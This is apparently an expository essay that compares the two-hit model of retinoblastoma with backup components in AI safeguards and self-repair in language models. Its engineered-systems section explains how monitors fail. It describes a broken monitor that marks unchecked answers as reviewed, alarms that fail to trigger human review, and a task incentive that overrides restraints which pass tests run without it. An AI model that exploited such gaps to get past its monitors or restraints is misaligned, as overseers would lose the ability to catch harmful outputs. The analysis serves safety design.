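Some retinal growths, called retinomas or retinocytomas, stay benign even though they have lost both copies of RB1. In *Germline mutations in retinoma patients*, Abouzeid, Schorderet and colleagues (2009) report that pathologists found retinoma next to the cancer in 20 of 128 eyes removed for retinoblastoma. Both kinds of tissue lacked working RB1 and could share the same mutation. But the retinoma cells made proteins typical of senescence, a state in which a cell permanently stops dividing, and had fewer changes elsewhere in their DNA than the cancer cells. This suggests that a cell can lose both copies, form a small benign growth and become malignant only after something else changes.

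Abouzeid and colleagues found little evidence that milder RB1 mutations explain the benign growths called retinomas. They identified 11 different inherited mutations in 17 people with retinoma, and eight of these cut the protein short. In two families, the same severe mutation caused cancer in both eyes of some members and only retinomas in others. One patient's retinoma turned malignant in adulthood.

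Francis and colleagues detected at least one later change, besides the loss of RB1, in every tumour. The most common were extra copies of parts of chromosome 1 (67% of tumours) and chromosome 6 (59%), and 23% had a mutation in the BCOR gene. But these tumours came from eyes that doctors could not save or chose not to, so they had had time to accumulate changes. *Somatic genomic alterations in retinoblastoma beyond RB1 are rare* (Kooi, Mol and colleagues, 2016) reports that, apart from RB1, only BCOR and one other gene had mutations in more than one of 71 tumours. Larger chromosome changes were common, especially in children diagnosed late, but often seemed to affect only some of a tumour's cells.

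A change present in only part of a tumour probably arose after the tumour had started to grow. Francis and colleagues could date 46 of the non-inherited RB1 mutations this way, and found 41 of them in essentially all the tumour cells. RB1 loss therefore comes first in nearly all cases. About 2% of retinoblastomas instead have normal RB1 and many extra copies of the oncogene MYCN.

It is less certain whether malignancy requires a third change. The organoids formed tumours so regularly after losing RB1 that a rare additional mutation is probably unnecessary, but a common mutation, or a change in gene activity without any mutation, could still be involved. *Cross-species genomic and epigenomic landscape of retinoblastoma* points to a change in gene activity, because several cancer genes behave abnormally in tumours whose DNA is otherwise fairly stable. Li and colleagues' two-hit organoids also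 contained a mixture of dividing cells and quiet, retinoma-like ones.

Even benign and malignant tissue can be hard to distinguish. In *Spatial transcriptomics of retinoblastoma* (2025), Moulin, Thevenet and colleagues mapped gene activity across a tumour from a three-year-old boy. One area was dividing rapidly and another was not, although both lacked pRB. The second area looked like a retinoma under the microscope but did not have the expected signs of senescence. This was only one tumour, but it shows why counts of retinomas are uncertain.

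Two hits in a susceptible cell appear to be enough to start abnormal growth. Further changes affect whether that growth becomes dangerous and how fast. This agrees with Knudson's more limited claim that two events determine the timing.

### Testing carriers before a tumour appears

Once researchers knew the sequence of RB1, doctors could look for the first hit in a blood sample. Since 2017 the standard staging system for retinoblastoma has included the result. Berry and colleagues give the categories as H1 for a person with a cancer-predisposing RB1 fault, H0 for one with two normal copies, and HX when the status is unknown. The test matters most for children who have tumours in one eye and no affected relatives, since more than 15% of them are carriers.

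A negative blood test doesn't always rule out an RB1 mutation. A mutation that arises in the embryo may be present in all of the child's cells or in less than 1% of them. When only some cells carry it, which geneticists call mosaicism, a blood sample can miss it. Calvert and colleagues report that about 5% of patients with one affected eye, no family history and a negative blood test later develop a tumour in the other eye. Two unrelated tumours would be far rarer, so most of these patients probably have a first hit in part of their body. Some specialists use a further category, H0*, for people who test negative and whose remaining risk of undetected mosaicism is below 1%.

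A positive result changes a child's care before any tumour appears. Calvert and colleagues describe eye examinations every three to four weeks until the age of three, often under anaesthesia. GeneReviews recommends such frequent checks for a shorter period. If doctors identify a carrier before birth, they can arrange an early term delivery, scan the retina for tumours too small to see in an ordinary examination, and treat any they find with a laser. Early detection improves survival and saves eyes. Relatives who did not inherit the fault can avoid the examinations.

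Developers could take the same approach to an AI safeguard that they find broken before it has caused any harm. The system's clean record would be no reason to wait, since the remaining safeguard could account for it. They could restrict what the system is allowed to do and test the remaining safeguard more often until they had fixed the broken one. Developers can often repair a safeguard such as a classifier, whereas doctors cannot restore the missing copy of RB1 in every cell of a child's body.

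### When treatment adds to the risk

Carriers remain at risk after the retina has matured, because every other tissue also began with one hit. Schonfeld, Kleinerman and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term risk of subsequent cancer incidence among hereditary and nonhereditary retinoblastoma survivors*, followed 1,128 survivors of the hereditary form and 924 of the non-hereditary form. Fifty years after diagnosis, 33.1% of the hereditary group had developed another cancer, compared with 5.0% of the non-hereditary group. The hereditary group had about 12 times as many cancers as the general population, and more than 300 times as many bone cancers. The non-hereditary group had no more cancers than the general population, although it must have included some unrecognised carriers. Bone tumours often show loss of heterozygosity around RB1, so the same two-hit process seems to operate outside the eye.

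For much of the twentieth century, doctors treated retinoblastoma with radiation, which kills tumour cells by damaging their DNA. It also damages DNA in the healthy tissue it passes through, where each of a carrier's cells has only one good copy of RB1. About 87% of the hereditary group in Schonfeld and colleagues' study had received radiotherapy. After 50 years, 34.6% of those patients had another cancer, compared with 20.8% of hereditary survivors who had not received it. The second group was small, and the plausible range for its figure is 8% to 33%.

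A smaller Danish study, *Incidence and Mortality of Second Primary Cancers in Danish Patients With Retinoblastoma*, does not show the same difference. Among hereditary patients, 41% of those who had received external radiotherapy developed another cancer by age 60, compared with 63% of those who had received none. The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimates were very imprecise. In both studies, doctors chose treatments according to the state of the disease and the practice of the time, so neither comparison is a fair experiment.

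The radiation dose and the location of the tumours provide better evidence. Calvert and colleagues cite a study of 1,604 patients in which the risk of bone and soft-tissue cancers rose with the dose and 69% of the osteosarcomas were in the head. Osteosarcoma usually occurs in the long bones of the limbs, so this points strongly to radiation treatment as the cause. Radiation may destroy the remaining copy of RB1 or damage other genes, and the survivor data cannot distinguish between the two. In either case, radiation is more dangerous for carriers, and doctors now try to limit their exposure.

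Fine-tuning an AI model to repair one safeguard could carry a similar risk, because the new training may alter weights that another safeguard depends on. The damage might not appear in a test of the repaired function, just as a doctor can't judge the health of the bone beside an eye tumour by seeing the tumour shrink. After such a repair, developers would also have to test the other safeguards separately.

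## Where the number of faults is not two: mice, MYCN tumours and dose-sensitive genes

In the early 1990s three research groups disabled one copy of Rb1, the mouse counterpart of RB1, in every cell of their animals. Children with the equivalent fault almost always develop retinoblastoma, but the mice never did. They developed pituitary and thyroid tumours instead, as MacPherson (2008) recounts in *Insights from mouse models into human retinoblastoma*. Embryos with no working copy died before birth because of a defective placenta, so researchers later removed both copies from the retina alone. Retinal cells then divided for longer than normal, and many died. The survivors had stopped dividing by three weeks after birth, and retinoblastoma still did not appear.

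Li and colleagues showed that human retinal organoids form tumours after the same two losses. The number of faults needed is therefore two for RB1 in the human retina, but it can be higher or lower in other species and for other genes.

### Two relatives of pRB

Mammals have two other proteins, p107 and p130, that partly resemble pRB and also restrain cell division by binding E2F. In the "pocket", the region that does much of the binding, p107 and p130 share 47% of their amino acids with each other but less than 21% with pRB, according to *Retinoblastoma Protein Paralogs and Tumor Suppression* (Flores and Goodrich, 2022). The proteins also tend to bind different members of the E2F family. Still, *p107 in the public eye* (Wirt and Sage, 2010) reports that when pRB is missing, p107 can bind the E2F proteins that pRB normally holds.

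In *Compensation by tumor suppressor genes during retinal development in mice and humans*, Donovan, Schweers and colleagues (2006) investigated whether this overlap protects mice. They first measured which protein was present at each stage. In the embryonic mouse retina, 62–77% of dividing cells contained p107 and only 4–6% contained pRB. Around birth the pattern reversed, and 76–87% of dividing cells contained pRB.

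In the retinas of embryos without the p107 gene, 54% of cells contained pRB instead of 4%. In retinas without the pRB gene, 7.3% of cells contained p107 two days after birth, instead of 0.3%. The 7.3% figure is low because few cells are still dividing at that age. The amount of p130 didn't change in either case.

To test whether the rise in p107 has a protective effect, Donovan and colleagues blocked p107 in retinal cells that already lacked pRB. The share of cells that went on dividing rose from 18% to 34%. In another experiment, they used a virus to delete Rb1 from scattered single cells in retinas without p107, then counted each cell's descendants. Of 190 cell families, 42 had more than two cells, compared with 11 of 313 in the controls.

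The protection also depended on how many copies of each gene were left. Mice with one copy of Rb1 and no p107 had only small patches of disordered retina. Mice with one copy of p107 and no Rb1 had much worse defects, including cells that kept dividing when they should have stopped. One copy of Rb1 can make up for the loss of p107, but it takes both copies of p107 to make up for the loss of Rb1.

Even two copies of p107 only partly replace pRB. In retinas without pRB, rods, the cells that detect dim light, failed to mature even though p107 levels had risen, and counting tumours alone would have missed this damage.

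This explains why mice born with one faulty copy of Rb1 do not develop retinoblastoma. To develop a tumour, such a mouse would have to lose its other copy of Rb1 and at least one copy of p107 in the same cell, which takes at least two more rare events. A human non-carrier also needs two, and has a risk of about 36 in a million. No laboratory is likely to breed enough mice to see a tumour at that rate.

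### Removing the backup as well

Retinoblastoma does appear in mice when researchers remove Rb1 together with one of its relatives. MacPherson's review gives these results:

| Genes missing in the mouse retina | Mice with retinoblastoma | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Rb1 | None | – |
| Rb1 and p107 | More than 60% | Visible from outside at 280 days on average |
| Rb1 and p130 | 29 of 29, in both eyes | Visible from outside at 128 days on average |
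| Rb1, p130 and one copy of p107 | 45 of 45, in both eyes | Tumours at 8–14 weeks |
| Rb1, p107 and p53 | All, in both eyes | Mice close to death at 100 days on average |

The last two rows come from a different strain, which loses Rb1 in a different pattern of cells, so their timings are not strictly comparable with the others. The contrast between p107 and p130 is more reliable because researchers tested both in the same strain. Every mouse without Rb1 and p130 got tumours, more than twice as fast as mice without Rb1 and p107.

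Losing both copies of two genes may still not be enough to cause a tumour. MacPherson suggests that something else must also go wrong in mice without Rb1 and p107, because their tumours take a long time to appear and many of the mice never develop one. Mice without Rb1 and p130 seem to need fewer additional faults. Kaewkhaw and Rojanaporn note that these mice's tumours have fewer other DNA changes.

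### Whether the rise in p107 is a response to the loss

MacPherson doubts that the rise in p107 is what protects the mice. The p107 gene is normally active in dividing cells, and retinas without pRB contain more dividing cells than they should late in development, so the extra p107 could reflect the extra division. In support of this, researchers had found the increase only after birth or in cultures that imitate that period, and not in embryonic retinas without pRB. Also, p130 is the stronger suppressor in the retina, yet its level does not change.

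An increase in p107 would be expected both from a backup and from ordinary cell division, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Wirt and Sage explain that E2F switches on the p107 gene, which has two binding sites for it. When a cell loses pRB, E2F becomes more active and drives both cell division and the production of p107, which then restrains E2F.

Cells without pRB divided more when p107 was blocked, so p107 was restraining them, whatever had caused its level to rise. The need for two copies suggests that the amount of p107 matters too. But neither result shows that the increase prevents tumours, since the normal amount might be enough. MacPherson also points out that mouse retinas make less cyclin D1 after losing pRB. Cyclin D1 helps switch off all three proteins, so p107 and p130 could become more active without becoming more abundant.

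The evidence on whether pRB also rises when p107 is lost is mixed. Donovan and colleagues saw pRB rise in retinas without p107 and could not explain how. Wirt and Sage cite work in which p107-deficient mice showed no significant rise in pRB or p130, and they suggest that a main function of p107 may be to back up pRB.

### A spare that runs and a spare that starts

The two relatives of pRB, p130 and p107, back it up in different ways. Some mature cells of the mouse retina always contain both pRB and p130, so p130 is already there if pRB is lost. In dividing cells after birth, p107 is scarce until pRB is lost, so protection depends on the cell switching on p107.

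A backup that starts only after the main safeguard fails can take time to work. Donovan and colleagues describe earlier work on mouse fibroblasts, which are connective tissue cells. When researchers suddenly removed Rb1 from resting fibroblasts, p107 levels did not rise immediately and the cells began to divide again. Fibroblasts that had lacked pRB for longer had plenty of p107 and could stay at rest.

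A backup can also fail to start, which may be what happens in the human retina. Donovan and colleagues examined human fetal retinas from 9 to 23 weeks and found RB1 active throughout but very little p107. They then blocked RB1 in 11-week retinas with a molecule that had cut pRB about twentyfold in another cell type. Two days later, pRB had fallen in the retinal cells, but neither p107 nor p130 had risen. The result was the same in 14-week retinas.

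Donovan and colleagues think it unlikely that the remaining pRB was enough to keep p107 switched off, because the same treatment raised the activity of another pRB-controlled gene about tenfold. They suggest that human retinal cells keep the p107 gene tightly packed and hard to activate, but they did not test this. Whatever the reason, a list of the parts in human retinal cells would include the p107 gene, a backup that does not work there.

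The missing response may not fully explain why children get retinoblastoma and mice do not. Human retinoblastomas appear to start in developing cones. Mouse tumours look more like amacrine and horizontal cells, which connect other cells within the retina, so the disease may start in a different type of cell in mice. MacPherson expects the explanation to involve several differences in how cells regulate all three proteins.

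p130 is not always the better backup either. Flores and Goodrich report that mice get lung cancer, after a long delay, if certain lung cells lose Rb1 and p107, but not if they lose Rb1 and p130. In the intestine, p107 rises after the loss of pRB but does not prevent overgrowth. So how well a backup works in one tissue is a poor guide to how well it works in another.

### When half the product is too little

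In haploinsufficiency, one good copy of a gene does not make enough protein. Hohenstein (2004), in *Tumour Suppressor Genes*, describes a study of 217 mice born with one working copy of the gene for p53. Half the tumours from mice under 18 months old still had that copy, as did 85% of those from older mice. Under the two-hit model, the tumours should have lost it.

The researchers checked whether the remaining copy still worked. They sequenced its entire coding region in two tumours and found no fault. When they irradiated mice, cell death increased in tumours that had kept the copy, as it does in healthy tissue, but not in tumours that had lost it. These results are strong evidence that the copy was functional, but weaker evidence that the missing copy caused every one of these tumours, since old mice often develop cancer anyway.

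*PTEN breast cancer susceptibility* (Alimonti, 2010) summarises experiments by Alimonti's own group with smaller reductions. The PTEN protein damps a growth signal. Female mice that made 80% of the normal amount developed breast tumours without losing either copy of the gene. At 50%, breast tumours were more common, and mice also developed cancer of the uterus and precancerous growths in the prostate. The prostate was unaffected at 80%, so the amount needed differs between tissues.

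Alimonti calls this a continuum model, in which risk increases gradually as the amount of a suppressor falls. Anything that lowers production could therefore raise the risk, even without a hit to either copy of the gene. He reports that fewer than 5% of non-inherited breast tumours have a PTEN mutation or deletion, but more than half have reduced PTEN protein. These human figures don't establish that the low PTEN came first, since a tumour might reduce PTEN after it forms. The mice are better evidence of a cause because they had low PTEN from birth.

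Partial losses are also difficult to detect. Pathologists usually look for PTEN by staining a tissue sample, which can show whether it is present or absent. But Alimonti's group found that tumours with slightly or moderately reduced PTEN still stained positive and looked the same as healthy samples, even though the reduction was large enough to matter.

SMAD4, another suppressor, is a more disputed case. People who inherit one faulty copy can develop many polyps, or benign growths, in the gut. Alberici, Gaspar and colleagues (2008), in *Smad4 haploinsufficiency*, stained 13 polyps from six patients. In the cells of the gut lining, four polyps had kept the SMAD4 protein, three had lost it, and six had some cells with it and some without. Two earlier studies had found that most polyps lose the normal copy.

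Alberici and colleagues conclude that one fault often starts a polyp and that loss of the second copy comes later. The mixed polyps fit this sequence, but nine of the 13 polyps showed at least some loss. The other four had kept the protein, but two of them came from a patient whose inherited mutation changes a single amino acid, so the stain might also mark the faulty protein. The remaining two came from patients whose mutations cut the protein short, and are better evidence that a polyp can grow with the normal copy intact.

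Their laboratory results show more directly that half the dose has an effect. Mouse stem cells with one working copy of the gene made about half the normal amount of SMAD4 protein, and their response to two growth-controlling signals was between that of normal cells and that of cells with no working copy. The activity of 79 genes changed in both kinds of mutant cell, and the size of the change depended on how much SMAD4 was left. In other experiments they cite, mice developed gut polyps after losing one copy of the gene only in their T cells, a type of immune cell. The fault and the growth it causes can therefore be in different cells.

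Whether one copy of a gene is enough can also depend on conditions. According to the review *Consequences of Chromosome Loss*, only about 3% of yeast genes cause a visible problem when one copy is missing and food is plentiful, but as many as 20% do when nutrients are limited.

### When the faulty product disables the good one

A dominant-negative fault can cost a cell far more than half the function. Suppose a cell makes equal amounts of good and faulty p53, the units combine at random in their usual groups of four, and a single faulty unit spoils a group. The proportion of groups with four good units is then

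(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%.

If the faulty copy made no protein, the cell would have half as many units, all of them good. It would keep about 50% of the function, provided that nearly all of these units still formed groups. That is roughly eight times as much function as it would keep if the faulty copy made a bad protein.

The share of groups that work depends heavily on the assumptions. If three-quarters of the units are faulty, only 1/256 of the groups are intact. If half the units are faulty but a group can tolerate one, the share that works rises from 1/16 to 5/16, or 31%, because one of the 16 possible combinations has no faulty units and four have exactly one.

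This may explain why, as De Voer and Valle observe, many cancers have TP53 mutations that change one amino acid in the protein, rather than the simple deletion that might have been expected. An altered protein that blocks its partners can give a cell a growth advantage while the other copy of the gene is still intact. De Voer and Valle also list DNMT3A and RUNX1 as genes in which such mutations contribute to leukaemia.

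Losing one copy of the p53 gene can also remove more than half of the normal p53 activity, as it did in mice in an experiment Hohenstein cites. The protein works in groups of four, and with half as many units, fewer may meet and combine. The same gene can therefore fit the two-hit model, make too little protein or make a harmful protein, depending on the mutation and the tissue.

### A growth signal that overrides intact brakes

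About 1.5% of retinoblastomas have normal RB1 and many extra copies of the oncogene MYCN, according to *Human Retinal Organoid Modeling Defines Developmental Window and Therapeutic Vulnerabilities in MYCN-Amplified Retinoblastoma* (Park, Cui and colleagues, 2025). This increase in copies, called amplification, is a gain of function, so it doesn't count as a hit in Knudson's sense.

Park and colleagues used a virus to add an overactive MYCN gene to human retinal organoids at different ages. Tumours grew in 5 of 20 organoids treated at 40–70 days, 24 of 30 treated at 70–120 days and 10 of 23 treated at 120–150 days. Organoids that received only a harmless marker gene stayed normal. The same fault was about three times as likely to cause a tumour at 70–120 days as at 40–70 days.

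Even then, most cells did not become cancerous. The number of cells with added MYCN fell sharply in the first two weeks, apparently because many died, and the tumours grew from a few survivors. Either the survivors were unusually tolerant of MYCN or something else in them had changed. The experiment shows that MYCN can start a tumour without an RB1 mutation, but it does not show that MYCN alone is enough to do so in any given cell.

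pRB may be present but inactive in such tumours. Ewens, Bhatti and colleagues (2017), in *Phosphorylation of pRb*, examined 245 retinoblastomas from patients with one affected eye. They found two RB1 mutations in 203 tumours, one in 29 and none in 13. Their test detects about 94% of mutations, so it should miss both in about one tumour out of 245 (0.06 × 0.06 × 245 = 0.9). Thirteen is far too many to explain in this way.

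Eighteen of the tumours had about 30 or more copies of MYCN, compared with two in a normal cell. Six of these had no RB1 mutation, four had one and eight had two, so amplification can also accompany the usual two hits. The median age at diagnosis was 9.5 months for children with amplified tumours and 24 months for the others.

Ewens and colleagues then stained five tumours for pRB and for pRB phosphorylated at a site that affects its binding to E2F. The one tumour with amplified MYCN and no RB1 mutation contained plenty of both. Two MYCN-amplified tumours with a single RB1 mutation also contained both, but less of the phosphorylated form. A typical tumour with two RB1 mutations and no amplification contained neither. They infer that tumours with intact RB1 genes have switched off the protein, and that loss of pRB function is necessary in every case.

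That conclusion rests heavily on one tumour, and it faces the same difficulty as the rise of p107 in mice. Every healthy cell phosphorylates pRB when it divides, so a fast-growing tumour would contain a lot of phosphorylated pRB even if something else had started the growth. Ewens and colleagues thought MYCN might raise a protein called SKP2, which destroys an inhibitor called p27 and so makes pRB easier to phosphorylate. But they found almost no SKP2 in the tumours, so how MYCN might inactivate pRB remains unclear.

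Treatment could depend on whether a tumour has lost RB1 or MYCN has overridden it. Park and colleagues tested THZ1, a drug that reduces the activity of genes such as MYCN. It halved the survival of their MYCN-driven cells at a concentration about 110 times lower than it did in Y79, an established retinoblastoma cell line without RB1. Y79 also has amplified MYCN, so extra copies of the gene alone do not predict the response. The comparison used only one line of each kind, so it needs further research before it can guide therapy.

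### The same patterns in engineered systems

Engineers also use backups that run continuously and backups that start on demand. Two classifiers that both screen every answer from an AI model are like pRB and p130 in a mature retinal cell. A human reviewer who sees an answer only after an alarm is more like p107, because the alarm has to work too. If the main safeguard fails with probability p1, the backup fails to start with probability s, and a backup that has started fails with probability p2, the chance of harm is

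p1 × [s + (1 − s) × p2].

With p1 and p2 both at one in a thousand and a backup that always starts, harm gets through once in a million cases. If the backup fails to start 5% of the time, harm gets through in about 51 cases per million. Improving the reviewer would hardly help, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the alarm.

Increased activity in a backup is ambiguous in AI systems too. Suppose a classifier breaks and human reviewers begin to report more dangerous answers. They may be catching everything the classifier now misses, or they may be seeing many more dangerous answers and catching the same fraction as before. To find out, developers would have to switch off the classifier in a closed test and count the dangerous answers that get past the reviewers. Researchers have done similar experiments inside language models, removing components and finding that some others take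 over.

A shortage of capacity resembles haploinsufficiency. If two reviewers can each check 60 cases an hour, losing one has no effect when 50 cases arrive an hour, but leaves 40 unchecked when 100 arrive. A test on a quiet day would miss the shortage.

Gradual weakening is as easy to miss with a pass-or-fail test. Suppose a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests drops from 99.9% to 99%. The model then complies ten times as often, but it would still refuse all 20 requests in a short test 82% of the time. Developers would need a much larger test to measure the rate, much as Alimonti's group needed more than a positive stain.

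A dominant-negative fault would be a broken monitor that also stops the others from working, for example by marking unchecked answers as already reviewed. The effect of broken monitors also depends on how the system combines their decisions. If half the monitors in a large pool approve everything, and panels of four are drawn from it at random, then a rule that all four must object leaves only one panel in 16 able to block an answer. If one objection is enough, 15 panels in 16 can block an answer, but there are more false alarms.

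An AI counterpart to MYCN amplification would be an incentive to finish a task that is strong enough to override a restraint that otherwise works. Developers who tested the restraint without that incentive would find it intact. Adding a second restraint of the same kind might not help, because the incentive could override both, just as excess CDK4 activity can inactivate the pRB made by two healthy copies of RB1. Developers would have to reduce the incentive or add a safeguard that it does not affect.

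## Language-model components that take over when others are removed

Researchers look for backups inside a language model by ablation. They switch off part of the trained network, run the rest on the same text and measure how much the output changes. Ablation is much like disabling a gene in a mouse, but far quicker, because researchers can restore the part and try another combination.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one, and a block of neurons that processes the information at each word. Every head and neuron adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. The higher a word's logit, the more likely the model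 is to choose it.

Researchers can measure compensation, which they call self-repair, because the components' outputs add up. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network must have made up the other 0.3.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. Three heads, which the researchers called name movers, did most of the copying of the right name to the end of the sentence.

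The researchers then ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about other people. The margin between the two names fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, now had a strong direct effect on the answer. Before the ablation, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, and one seemed to track the subject of each clause, which is the wrong name in this example.

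Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it cannot depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, which had 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that each required a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to the attention heads of a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

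Some of the recovery came from later attention heads that contributed more. The rest came from neurons that normally lower the logit of the most likely word, and lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues could not explain why a model would have this protection when it never loses a layer in normal use. They speculated that training occasionally breaks parts of a network and so favours networks that can cope.

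Both studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used ordinary text and ablated one head at a time in several model families. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but how much they did so varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the correct word's logit even rose after the removal of a head that had been supporting it.

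Rushing and Nanda traced up to about 30% of the repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the running total before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, without any other part taking over the head's job. They warn that much of what looks like self-repair could be a by-product of putting the network into a state it never reaches on real text.

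### A test for two-hit redundancy

Single ablations cannot settle whether a part has a backup. Let E1 be the loss of performance when researchers remove one part, E2 the loss when they remove another, and E12 the loss when they remove both. If the two parts back each other up as the copies of RB1 do, E1 and E2 should be small and E12 much larger than their sum. Here are four possible results for a model that prefers the correct answer by 10 logits:

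| Relationship between the parts | E1 | E2 | E12 | E12 ÷ (E1 + E2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each backs up the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Each contributes separately | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Their contributions overlap | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Neither matters for this task | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A perfect backup and a useless part look the same until researchers remove the part that the backup protects. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by constructing an example in which no measurement of either part in the intact network can distinguish them. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting a well-known finding, reported in the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), that researchers could remove 70–90% of the attention heads in BERT, an older language model, with little loss of performance. Some of those heads may have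 had backups, but others may not have mattered.

Gong and colleagues carried out the double removal on GPT-2 small, using the same two-name task. With all heads intact, the margin was 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, which is 2.2 times the sum of the two separate losses (1.30 / 0.58). Removing a random set of eleven heads produced no such excess.

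This is a two-hit pattern, though a weaker one than RB1's. Each single loss already reduces the margin by 11–12%. Losing both reduces it by only about half, and the model still picks the right name 71% of the time.

The eight backups also account for only part of the compensation. Before the ablation, the name movers added 2.52 logits to the margin, the backups added 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. After it, the backups added 1.68 and the other heads added 0.39. These changes recovered 2.28 logits, about 90% of the name movers' original contribution, and slightly more than half of the recovery came from heads outside the backup group. Wang and colleagues had already identified two heads that lower the score of the right name, and these have less effect when the name movers are missing.

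Even a good backup doesn't help in a common-cause failure, where the main part and its backup both lose an input they depend on. In GPT-2, heads in earlier layers signal which name to avoid, and the name movers and their backups both use that signal. When Gong and colleagues removed a group of these earlier heads, the margin fell by 1.31 logits, as much as when they removed all eleven name movers and backups.

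### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components do not sit idle until something else fails. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They then weakened this signal in steps and finally reversed it, rather than deleting it. A component that switches on only in an emergency should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, whereas one that is always connected to the signal should respond in proportion to every step.

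Ahmad and colleagues found proportional responses in 68 of the 81 components they tested. Of these, 52 worked against the main signal, and they call these counterweights. When the main signal weakens, a counterweight pushes back less, so the answer changes less than expected even though the counterweight does not replace the lost signal. Similarly, a car that loses engine power slows down less if the driver eases off the brake at the same time.

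Gong and colleagues' own data fit a proportional response. When they reduced the name movers' output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%.

A simple model shows how to distinguish a counterweight from a real backup. Suppose the main part adds m to the margin. The other part adds b while the main part is working and b + g when it is gone. Then:

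- E1 = m − g
- E2 = b
- E12 = m + b

E12 therefore exceeds E1 + E2 by g, whatever the value of b. If m = 10, g = 10 and b = 0, removing either part alone leaves the margin unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 10, as with RB1. For a pure counterweight with m = 10, g = 7 and b = −7, removing the main part lowers the margin by 3, removing the counterweight raises it by 7, and removing both lowers it by 3. The effect of the double loss again exceeds the sum of the single effects (3 against −4), but it is no worse than losing the main part alone.

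So E12 also has to be much larger than either E1 or E2. The eleven GPT-2 heads meet this stricter test because the double loss is more than four times either single loss and the backups contribute positively even when the name movers are working. The backups can respond in proportion, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, and still protect the answer, just as p107 can restrain mouse retinal cells whatever causes its level to rise.

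Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads on GPT-2's name task. Seven responded in proportion, all as counterweights. But the 81 components come only from the true-or-false task, and the researchers chose them because their effect on words such as "true" and "false" was easy to read from the weights, so the ratio of counterweights to other components may not hold elsewhere.

### How the choice of measurement changes the result

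The same ablation can appear harmless or harmful depending on what researchers measure. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with what they learned in training. In one model, Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads favoured the learned answer. Removing all 21 often changed the answer, but in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of them alone did not. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

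The single removals still lowered the margin of the learned answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, which was often too little to change the top answer. Purely additive contributions can produce a two-hit pattern in this way. If a model favors the right answer by 10 logits and two heads contribute 6 each, its answer stays right when either head is removed but becomes wrong when both are.

RB1 also seems to work by a threshold, because one good copy makes enough pRB. The effects of the two losses on the protein roughly add up, but the cell's behaviour changes only after both. A threshold still gives real protection, but the first loss can be detected. Developers who record a model's margin as well as its answers could notice the damage before a second fault makes the answer wrong.

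Some measures exaggerate joint effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Removing ten heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of removing them one at a time for one type of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others. But the study measures effects by KL divergence, which reflects how much the removal changes the model's outputs. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so two equal shifts in the same direction have twice the sum of their separate effects, even if the heads don't interact. Ratios of 1.27 to 1.48 are therefore weak evidence of backups.

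### How common compensation is

Some form of compensation appears in every family of models where researchers have looked carefully, but its extent varies with the task. Gong and colleagues tested eight models other than GPT-2 on their ability to continue a repeated sequence. They removed the four heads most responsible for this ability, known as induction heads, and then ten more that their method had identified as likely backups. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but in three, removing the next-strongest induction heads did even more. Gong and colleagues also removed four different groups of heads from GPT-2 small and measured the effects on two tasks. The method's scores had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the repair that each remaining head provided, so it is still difficult to find backups that nobody has already mapped.

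Backup can also work in only one direction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five most obvious induction heads of GPT-2 large cut the model's benefit from repetition by 3.6%. Removing the rest of a much larger group of connected heads that includes them cut it by 102%, so the model did slightly worse than if repetition had given it no help. Removing the whole group cut it by 108.5%, close to the sum of the two. The rest of the group can therefore replace the five, but not the reverse. Whether the ability looks robust or fragile depends on which heads a test removes first.

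### Geneformer and the two meanings of redundancy

The most systematic study of double and triple removals used a model that processes genes instead of words. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. The parts removed were features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons that a second network helps to identify. Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three features, mostly with related biological functions such as cell division. Using data from 200 cells, Kendiukhov removed each feature alone, each pair within a group and all three together, and measured how features near the end of the network changed.

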